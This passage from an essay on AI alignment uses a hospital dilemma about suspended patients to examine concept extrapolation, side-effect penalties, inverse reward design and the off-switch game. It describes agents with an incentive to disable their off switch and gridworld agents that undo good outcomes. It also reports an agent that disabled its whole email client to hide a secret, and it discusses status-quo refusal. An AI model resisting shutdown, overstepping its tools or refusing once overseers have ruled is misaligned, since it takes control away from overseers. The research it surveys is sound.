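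The system could instead weight the extensions by the probability it assigns to each. Suppose it gives present function 60%, capacity to recover 30% and continuing identity 10%. A suspended patient with intact memories then has a 40% chance of counting as alive. If saving the man is worth 10 points, and taking a living person's kidney without consent does 20 points of harm, the expected harm is 8 and the surgeon operates. If the two protective extensions had 60% between them, the expected harm would be 12 and the surgeon wouldn't operate. Nobody has specified the percentages. The rule also lets a large enough benefit override a firm prohibition, which the hospital's directors presumably didn't intend.

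Armstrong proposes a form of weighing with diminishing returns, in which the system adds up the logarithms of the rewards. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and each can produce one happy person or ten videos of happy people. If it simply added people and videos together, it would make 1,000 videos and no happy people. With $x$ units spent on people, it would instead maximize:

$$\log x + \log\big(10(100-x)\big)$$

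The highest value is at $x = 50$, which gives 50 happy people and 500 videos. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single extension that gives a plan no value is enough to rule it out. In such cases this rule is as cautious as the first.

Mixing extensions fails when they require opposite actions. If a suspended patient is dead, her family may have a right to bury her, but if she is alive, burying her would kill her. Armstrong accepts that his method doesn't really work for directly opposed values and calls it "more a placeholder than a full method".

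A system can also follow the purpose behind the concept, as judges often do with old laws. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how a system should extend his wish for a high bank balance, Armstrong said he would find out what Filan wanted the money for. The rest would then be a factual question. If the hospital's instruction exists to protect people's futures, brain activity mattered mainly as a sign that a patient had a future, so the suspended patients with intact memories should be protected.

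The instruction's purpose provides a better reason than the other rules do, because it explains why one extension should be dropped, while weighing only gives that extension less influence. But the purpose can be ambiguous too. If the instruction is meant to protect a patient's future and she would wake up with no memories, it is unclear whether that future is hers. The instruction might also exist so that people can trust their doctors, in which case the hospital's promises to them before suspension matter.

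The last option is for the system to ask the ethics committee about the patients on whom the extensions differ, following DivDis. Two questions are enough if the committee has a view. One about a patient with intact memories separates present function from the other two extensions, and one about a patient without memories separates those two from each other. Armstrong calls asking a "practical stopgap" for current systems and doesn't expect it to work in the end. He suggests that a system might work from an idealized version of human feedback, but idealizing the feedback is another extrapolation.

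### Inferring concepts and values together

To find the purpose of an instruction, the system might study what people did in the past. This can mislead it if those people understood their situation differently. For example, doctors have sent many people without a heartbeat to the morgue. That looks like evidence that death depends on present function, but those doctors also believed that none of these people could recover.

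*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals from her behavior. In its example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she assumes the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who thinks she knows about the route through the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

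The standard method assumes that a person plans with an accurate picture of the world, $T$. Rane and colleagues instead infer her reward $R$ and her simplified picture $\tilde{T}$ together from her path $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

They also give a limit on how much a system's performance can differ depending on whether it takes her picture into account:

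$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \big\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

The last factor measures how far her picture is from the truth, $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is how much she values the next step compared with the current one. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 times when $\gamma = 0.99$. So over long periods, a small misunderstanding can in the worst case lead to a large loss of reward.

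The researchers tested both methods on simulated people in mazes with two goals, pink and yellow. Some walls had gaps that a person might not notice. In the hardest scenario, the person preferred pink but didn't know about the gaps, so she reached pink in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

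Then 100 human participants watched the same paths. In the hardest scenario, 70% correctly inferred the person's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one. This is some evidence that people take each other's concepts into account, but the correlations come from only four scenarios. The instructions also warned participants that a person might not notice the gaps, and the experimenters asked them directly whether she had, so people without those hints might do worse.

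In the hospital case, the joint method would remove a bad argument for present function, because the old records are just as consistent with doctors who cared about recovery but thought it was impossible. However, Rane and colleagues knew in advance which features a person might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more. The method also infers a concept that the person already has, and no doctor in the records had a concept of suspension.

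### Why examples never settle an extension

The main objection to concept extrapolation is that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many extensions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented word. Something is *grue* if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

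The same trick works on the ward, where "alive" might mean "able to recover" until the end of 2030 and "showing brain activity now" from then on. No record from before 2031 could count against this meaning. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's existence, and more pointing won't settle which.

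In the AXRP interview, Filan illustrated the objection with the Bitcoin blockchain, which gets longer nearly every day. Any value could in principle reverse when the chain reaches a new length, so a system always faces a situation its examples don't cover. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, just as scientists do. The reversals are also more complicated, other human values don't behave like that, and most people would say they don't want theirs to.

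He also suggested that strange extensions would tend to cancel out, because each one has an opposite. Filan objected that by the same logic, "human happiness is good tomorrow" would cancel out "human happiness is bad tomorrow", and the system would give happiness no weight. To avoid this, the system needs a *prior*, a judgment of how likely each extension is before seeing the evidence. If it gives the ordinary extension a 99% probability and the reversed one 1%, happiness keeps 98% of its value. The prior determines the result, and the examples can't supply it.

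Preferring simple extensions helps only if everyone agrees on what is simple. Goodman pointed out that if people had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", they would need to mention a date to define "green". Likewise, an extension that doctors would find bizarre might be simple in terms of a system's unfamiliar ontology.

The usual reply is that people share habits of generalizing. They have similar senses and brains, learn from similar experiences, and almost never consider an extension like grue. A system that learned these habits would produce a much shorter and more sensible list. There is some evidence that systems can learn them. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* reports that ordinary language models were bad at inferring the intended task from an ambiguous specification, but that large enough models trained on human feedback came close to human participants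 or beat them.

This is a good reply to grue. It doesn't help much with the suspended patients, because the extensions of "alive" differ even without a strange date. Present function, capacity to recover and continuing identity are all natural ways for a person to generalize the concept.

Shared habits also become less reliable as situations become stranger. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that makes partly sentient teddy bears from cloned human brain tissue, which are good companions and are liked by their owners. He doubts that most people have a ready answer to whether this is acceptable, and thinks their view may depend on which comparison occurs to them first. Someone who thinks of pets may be more likely to accept the bears than someone who thinks of servants. Likewise, a committee member may be more likely to want to protect the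 patients if they compare suspension to a coma rather than to death. Armstrong still thinks that people rarely extend their values in disastrous ways, though he concedes that people are more likely than AI systems to end up with something "actively evil".

Finally, people can generalize a concept in the same way and still be wrong. One of Armstrong's favorite examples of a successful extension is from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A system built in 1776 to generalize as the people around it did would probably have omitted that extension.

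## Reversible and status-quo actions while the question is open

The ethics committee hasn't decided whether suspended patients count as alive, and the man who needs a kidney is getting worse. Until the committee rules, the hospital system needs a *conservative default*, a rule for acting while a gap is open. The usual rule is to prefer actions that can be undone, or to leave things as they are. These are often the same, but leaving a burning house alone does damage that nobody can undo.

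### What waiting is worth

In the earlier example, saving the man was worth 10 points, and taking a living person's kidney without consent did 20 points of harm. The system thought that a suspended patient with intact memories had a 40% chance of counting as alive. The operation is therefore worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4:

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

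Never operating is worth 0, so a system that had to make a final choice today would operate. If it can wait for the committee's ruling, it will operate only if the committee decides that the patient is dead. With $c$ as the cost of the delay, waiting is worth:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 - c = 6 - c$$

Waiting is better if the expected loss from the delay is less than 4, the expected loss that waiting avoids ($0.4 \times 10$). The benefit of operating appears in both calculations and cancels out, unless the delay puts it at risk. Here it does, because the man may die during the delay. If the chance of that is $d$, the expected loss from the delay is $6d$, so the system should wait as long as $d$ is below two thirds.

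The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. People who preserve a valley this year can still build on it next year, but they can't undo building on it. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, often called *option value*, that a simple comparison of today's expected values leaves out. This is true even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

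The argument is much weaker for actions that people can undo. If surgeons could return the kidney, so that a mistake lost only 1 point in total, operating now would be worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 1 = 5.6$ points. Waiting would then be better only if the delay lost less than 0.4 points.

The value of waiting also depends on whether an answer arrives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the committee never agrees, and that the system would then operate anyway. Waiting is worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, minus the loss from delay, so it is worthwhile only if that loss is no more than 2, compared with 4 when an answer is certain. If no answer will ever come, waiting only makes the outcome worse. Missing facts sometimes emerge on their own, for example when the first restarts succeed or fail, but a missing judgment has to be worked out by somebody, so a system that waits without asking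 anyone is unlikely to get one.

The calculation assumes a 60% forecast of how the committee will rule and point values that nobody has settled. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much an action would limit later options without first deciding which outcomes matter.

### Relative reachability

The usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. If $r$ is the reward for the task, the agent maximizes:

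$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new state of the world is from a *baseline* $s'$, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. An agent crossing a room saves only a second or two by knocking over a vase in its path, so it walks around the vase.

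Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, based their penalty on how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ under plan $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

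The simplest penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It is at its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all $n$ possible states $z$, counting only losses and not gains:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z} \max\big\{0,\; R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z)\big\}$$

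Suppose a room has ten vases that an agent can break but not mend, and that how long anything takes doesn't matter ($\gamma = 1$). There are 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases, and at first the agent can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase, it can reach 512, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks all ten, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999.

So more damage brings a larger penalty, but the first vase accounts for half of it and the tenth adds only about 0.001. In the hospital, once the system had irreversibly harmed a few of the forty patients, harming another would add almost nothing to its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That could fix the problem, but it would again require a judgment about what matters.

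The penalties were tested in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route requires pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route requires only pushing it aside. Agents with the simplest penalty took the short route because the penalty was the same either way, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

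### Attainable utility preservation

States can also matter because of what an agent could do from them. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, gives the agent a set of extra goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward it could expect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing:

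$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, suppose that if an agent does nothing, it could still earn 10 for one extra goal and 6 for another. If a shortcut would reduce the 10 to 4, the change is 6 out of a total of 16, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is about 0.25. A slower route that reduces the 10 only to 9 has a penalty of about 0.04, so the agent prefers the slower route unless the shortcut is worth at least 0.21 more.

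The agent doesn't pursue the extra goals, and they don't have to include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that five were enough to prevent a side effect. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. Someone who breaks a factory's machine interferes with every plan that uses it, including plans nobody has thought of yet.

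The penalty also applies when an action increases what the agent could achieve. An agent can't achieve anything once it is switched off, so disabling its off switch increases what it could achieve, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases can get in the way of changes that people want.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a vase to a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

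| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (2018 version) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, penalizing only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
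| Same, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The last two rows differ from the successful version only in their baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized increases. The results are therefore better evidence about these two choices than about which measure is superior. The test worlds are also very small. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every state with every other, which is infeasible in a setting as complex as a hospital.

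### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so agents using either measure took the sushi off the belt to stop him from eating it. An agent in a hospital might try to prevent every irreversible change, including the death of a terminally ill patient who had chosen not to postpone it.

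Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In the vase gridworld, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Many of the agents therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

This would be disastrous on the suspended ward. Some of the forty would presumably be dead without the system's invention, so a system that tried to return the world to how it would be without its influence would have a reason to let them die.

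The *stepwise* baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the patients are suspended, their survival is part of the baseline. But the comparison has to extend far enough into the future. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. With $\gamma = 0.996$ and an extra goal of staying on, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though the agent will be shut down if it keeps doing nothing. Comparing the two futures several steps later reveals the real difference.

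Even with this correction, the baseline can be a bad one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the suspension equipment needs constant attention and "doing nothing" includes not looking after it, the patients die in the baseline, and taking their kidneys would close off very few options by comparison.

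The designers could define the baseline as keeping the equipment running, just as Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining it as following the road. This is sensible, but they point out that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Someone must also judge which activities count as carrying on as normal. Newer methods still rely on this judgment. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, but its guarantee assumes that the baseline action is harmless.

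### Planning for the worst plausible goal

A system can also be cautious about the instruction itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. Suppose an engineer designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava and never thinks to mention lava. The robot would have behaved the same in those tests whether she hated lava or loved it, so we can't tell from her reward function which is true.

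In the paper's formula, the reward for a route is $w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the route's features, such as how much grass it crosses, and $w$ lists their weights. The probability that $w$ is what the designer really wanted is:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

$\tilde{w}$ is the reward she wrote, $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind, and $\tilde{\phi}$ describes how a robot with that reward behaves there. A higher $\beta$ means more trust in her skill, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done. A goal is plausible if the reward she wrote produces behavior that is good by that goal's standard in the environment she had in mind.

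The robot then draws a sample of plausible goals and chooses the route $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Suppose crossing the lava is worth 8 plus an unknown amount for the lava itself, and going around it is worth 6. If the sampled values for lava are +5, 0 and −20, crossing is worth 13, 8 or −12, so the robot goes around.

In the experiments, training maps had no lava, and about 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove through it, while robots using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Inverse reward design worked even when the robots had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It did much worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a target.

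The hospital could make the same mistake. If its software labels each patient "living" or "dead" before considering what the directors might have wanted, the labels will hide what is unusual about the ward. With the full charts, the software could recognize that the directors wrote their instruction for patients who had either both activity and a prospect of recovery, or neither.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it hadn't seen one before. They expect asking the designer will be important. The method also works only if the candidate goals include the true goal or something close to it. If the candidates involve only heartbeats and brain activity, for example, the system can't give weight to a patient's wish to see her children grow up.

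The baseline problem turns up here too, in an appendix to the paper. Compare operating and waiting, with the same points as before:

| Point of comparison | Action | Value if the patient is dead | Value if the patient is alive | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting counts as 0 | Operate | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Waiting counts as 0 | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating counts as 0 | Operate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
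| Operating counts as 0 | Wait | −10 | +10 | −10 |

The difference between the two actions is the same in both halves of the table. But a system that avoids the worst case will choose whichever action, waiting or operating, it uses as the baseline. An ordinary expected-value calculation doesn't have this problem, because changing the baseline changes both totals by the same amount.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three points of comparison: the robot's initial state, its typical behavior in training, and the other routes it could take. Typical training behavior worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes policies that prefer actions whose reward varies little between the plausible goals. Such policies would favor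 waiting in the first half of the table and operating in the second, for the same reason.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

The man who needs a kidney may die while the committee deliberates, and his death would also be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's argument counts it as a loss from delay. The stepwise penalties leave it out, because doing nothing has a penalty of zero by definition. His death would affect the choices of a system that used them only if its task reward already included saving him.

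One reply is that doctors have long distinguished killing from letting die, and that a system explicitly banned from taking organs should do the same. This is reasonable for the kidney operation but much less convincing as a rule for every gap, because it would also excuse a system that watched the suspension equipment fail and did nothing.

A better response is to look for an action that keeps both patients' options open. Dialysis might keep the man alive for months while the hospital searches for another donor, and doctors can try it without a theory of what "living" means. They could also wake one of the suspended patients and ask whether she would donate a kidney, but that is risky because the restart may fail and kill her.

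Such an action won't always exist. If dialysis fails and the man has only days left, the system has to choose between two irreversible outcomes, and a general preference for reversible actions no longer helps.

### Changes that only look reversible

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on how a system describes the world. If a forestry company fells an ancient wood and plants the same number of trees, a system that only counts trees will classify the damage as reversed, but someone who knows about the fungi, insects and hollow trunks of an old wood will disagree. People could make the same mistake for decades before anyone had the concept needed to notice it.

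The same error could occur on the ward. If the system describes patients only by their vital signs, it will count stopping a heart for six years and restarting it as perfectly reversible, even if the patient wakes up without her memories. If it also checks memories and finds them intact, it might conclude that leaving people suspended for another year does no harm. But a patient's daughter will have turned seven without her, and waking the mother afterwards won't restore the year they missed together.

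This is a serious problem for a conservative default, because a missing concept can make waiting look harmless. Adding more random goals to the attainable-utility penalty wouldn't help if they all use the same description of the world. When two situations are identical in that description, every goal defined in its terms must score them equally.

The system could use a more detailed description, such as its model of how intact the connections between brain cells are, which might reveal damage that doctors have no word for. But in a detailed enough description, no action is reversible. A nurse who walks through the ward moves air molecules that will never return to exactly the same positions. To judge whether an action is reversible, the system therefore needs some idea of which details matter, which it was meant to do without.

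As a practical compromise, the system can preserve the original patients, and anything else the open question is about, in as much detail as possible, whether or not anyone knows what the details are for. It can treat air molecules and bed linen as replaceable. This relies on the overseers knowing roughly where the important thing is, even if they don't know what it is. It would protect a patient's brain tissue, but not her year with her daughter, since that isn't located in her body.

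### Caution or status quo bias

A preference for leaving things alone can also be a bias. People often favor an arrangement because it already exists, and an AI system trained on their judgments could easily learn to do the same.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to objections to raising human intelligence, since few people who oppose raising it would like to lower it.

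On the ward, the system might refuse either to wake patients earlier than planned or to keep them suspended longer. This could be justified if the doctors chose the date because they expect a treatment for stroke damage by then, or if the patients have made plans around it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a change can be good reasons against it. But if the only reason for the date is that it is already on the calendar, the system has no grounds for preferring it.

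We can test the kidney operation in a similar way by switching the starting point. Suppose surgeons have already given the man a suspended patient's kidney by mistake. Most people would not want them to take it back while the committee deliberates. A defender of the default can explain both judgments without appealing to the status quo, because each operation would risk serious, irreversible harm.

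The objection therefore applies less to option value than to a plain rule to do nothing. Option value is a reason to wait only when waiting keeps more possibilities open, and only until an answer arrives. If the equipment is about to fail, it is a reason to act. A system that still refused to act after the committee had ruled would be showing the bias that Bostrom and Ord describe.

### What developers ask for and what agents do

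Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and calls for the model to find the best action in situations that rules fail to anticipate. Under this approach, caution would be one consideration among several. The system could then recognize that doing nothing can be dangerous, but the patients' protection would depend on how well it weighs those considerations.

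OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns of an assistant that misunderstands its task and deletes the files on a user's desktop. It says models should consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. It also recommends controlling side effects, to limit the damage if a model understands the task but makes a mistake. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

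This guidance works well for files and payments, where people largely agree on what counts as a side effect. To apply it to the ward, a system would have to decide whether the man's death is a side effect of waiting, or whether the patients' survival is a side effect of inventing suspension. The same choices about the baseline caused trouble in the gridworlds.

Current agents don't reliably show even the simpler kind of caution. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested were about as ready to act on shared or live systems as on systems where the damage would be contained. An agent with a sensible conservative default should be much less ready to act on the shared or live ones.

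In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on 618 tasks in nine simulated apps. They gave each task up to four everyday hazards, such as a message from a third person who wants something different from what the user wants. In another, the agent tries to make a change, such as a payment, and gets an error that doesn't show whether the change went through. The agent should check before trying again, because otherwise it may pay twice.

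When all the hazards that fitted a task were present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The strongest models lost the most, with Claude Fable 5.1 falling from 96.6% to 56.0%. The ambiguous error alone made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise completed. Many failures do no lasting damage, so these numbers don't measure how often the models took destructive actions. But they suggest that a model can be skilled at a task and still not take care when the state of the world is unclear.

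An agent can also do damage while trying to be careful. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test by twenty researchers of agents with email accounts and broad control of their own virtual machines. One agent was trying to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its entire email client. It never properly checked whether the secret was gone. This is a single case from a study designed to provoke failures, but it illustrates why "choose the protective action" is a poor rule for a system that doesn't consider what else the action will disable.

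### Applying the default to the ward

The case for leaving the suspended patients' kidneys alone is strong at first. Taking a kidney is irreversible, the committee can realistically rule within weeks, and waiting does little harm because dialysis is available. Defining the status quo causes no trouble as long as the hospital takes it to mean keeping the suspension equipment running. The system should treat a threat to that equipment as an emergency, not as part of the status quo.

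The case gets weaker if any of this changes. If the committee has stopped meeting, waiting won't produce a decision, so the system should press for one instead of quietly extending the delay. If the man has more than a two-thirds chance of dying before the ruling, the calculation at the start favors operating. The system still shouldn't operate, because the points and probabilities were guesses, and the directors banned taking a living patient's organs so that nobody would weigh her kidney against someone else's need. But it should tell the committee that the man will probably die before it rules.

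The default also needs an end date. The doctors suspended these patients for a limited period, and every extra year leaves them less time with people who are getting older. If the question is still open when a patient is due to wake up, the system should not extend her suspension merely because she is already suspended, since keeping her there is a new decision that needs its own justification.

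## Deciding when to ask a human

Because the hospital system has left the suspended patients alone, it has some time and could take the question to the ethics committee. The detectors described earlier might prompt it to ask, but they don't show whether the committee's answer will be any good. Asking also takes the committee's time and may delay other patients' treatment, so the system needs a way to tell when asking is worthwhile.

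### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled a very simple version of this decision. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to her and has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to object, which is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
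- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U$, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Compared with the robot's next best option, waiting gains:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

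The first quantity is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without her. If the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, both quantities are positive, so it has a reason to leave its off switch working. This is true even if it is very confident that the action is good. Her choice gives the robot free information about $U$, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

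But her choice helps the robot only if it depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would do at least as well by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler understands very little, so it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch.

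For a person who is more reliable than a toddler but still makes mistakes, the gain depends on how uncertain the robot is. If its beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value her interventions would lose if they were random. A robot that is certain about $U$ has $\sigma^2 = 0$, so it has no reason to wait for anyone who might overrule it wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a different model, that if people are imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

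Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty makes it defer to humans more but help less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the hospital system is considering an action that is worth +10 with a probability of 0.7 and −40 with a probability of 0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0, and acting is worth:

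$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 40 = -5$$

It could also pay a cost of 1 to ask a person who judges correctly with probability $q$, whether the action is good or bad, and then do what she says. That is worth:

$$0.7 \times q \times 10 - 0.3 \times (1-q) \times 40 - 1 = 19q - 13$$

If she is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 4.1 and is easily the best option. If she is right less than about 68% of the time, doing nothing is better. If she is right only half the time, asking is worth −3.5.

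Overconfidence makes the system's own judgment worse and also stops it from consulting someone who could correct it. If the system thought the action was 95% likely to be good, acting would seem to be worth 7.5 points and asking $11.5q - 3$, so it would ask only someone who was right more than 91% of the time and would no longer consult the person who is right 90% of the time. If the true probability were still 70%, the system would lose an average of 5 points by acting, while asking her would have gained 4.1.

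A person's overall accuracy can also be misleading. Someone who approves everything would be right 70% of the time here, which is above the cutoff of 0.68. But asking her is worth $7 - 12 - 1 = -6$, which is worse than acting without asking. The formula applies only to someone who is equally good at recognizing good and bad actions, so a system should pay particular attention to how often a person rejects bad actions.

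The system could protect itself from poor advice by treating her answer as evidence instead of an order. If she is right 60% of the time, her "yes" raises the probability that the action is good from 70% to about 78%. That isn't enough to justify acting, so the system would do nothing and lose only the effort of asking. However, a system that can discount her "yes" can also discount her "no", which removes her veto. Developers could let it ignore permission it distrusts but require it to obey every refusal. This works when doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true on the ward.

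### When the overseers lack the concept

An experienced doctor may be right about ordinary patients nearly every time. But if she judges whether someone is alive by pulse and brain activity, she will approve taking a kidney from any of the forty suspended patients. If the committee would decide to protect them once it understood what suspension was, then all her answers about the ward would be wrong, while deciding by coin toss would stop about half of the operations.

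Deference therefore loses much of its value when the overseers lack the concept that matters. Their past accuracy is a poor guide to $q$ because it comes from cases that the old concept covered. A system could raise $q$ by explaining the question clearly before asking it, but it would first have to recognize that the overseers' usual reliability doesn't carry over to the new case.

If the committee could reasonably decide either way even after a full explanation, there is no $q$ to estimate. Asking still makes sense because the committee has the authority to decide what the hospital's instruction means, so its ruling would settle the question in a way the system's guess would not. The formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only the value of an answer's accuracy.

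The overseers may also know things that the system doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's goals could lack a crucial fact and choose an action that the person knows would be disastrous. A committee member who has never thought about the nature of death may remember what the hospital promised these patients before it suspended them.

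### Asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar

A system facing something new may not have the probabilities that the calculation needs. A simpler rule is to ask whenever the situation is too different from those where someone has already given advice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that a rule of this kind can work even when some mistakes are irreparable.

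Most learning algorithms try everything and see what works, which is acceptable only if they can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever, the other to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No algorithm can be sure of choosing correctly on its own. They therefore give the agent a *mentor*, a person who will show it what she would do in its current situation. Their algorithm works like this:

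1. The agent works out what its usual policy would do.
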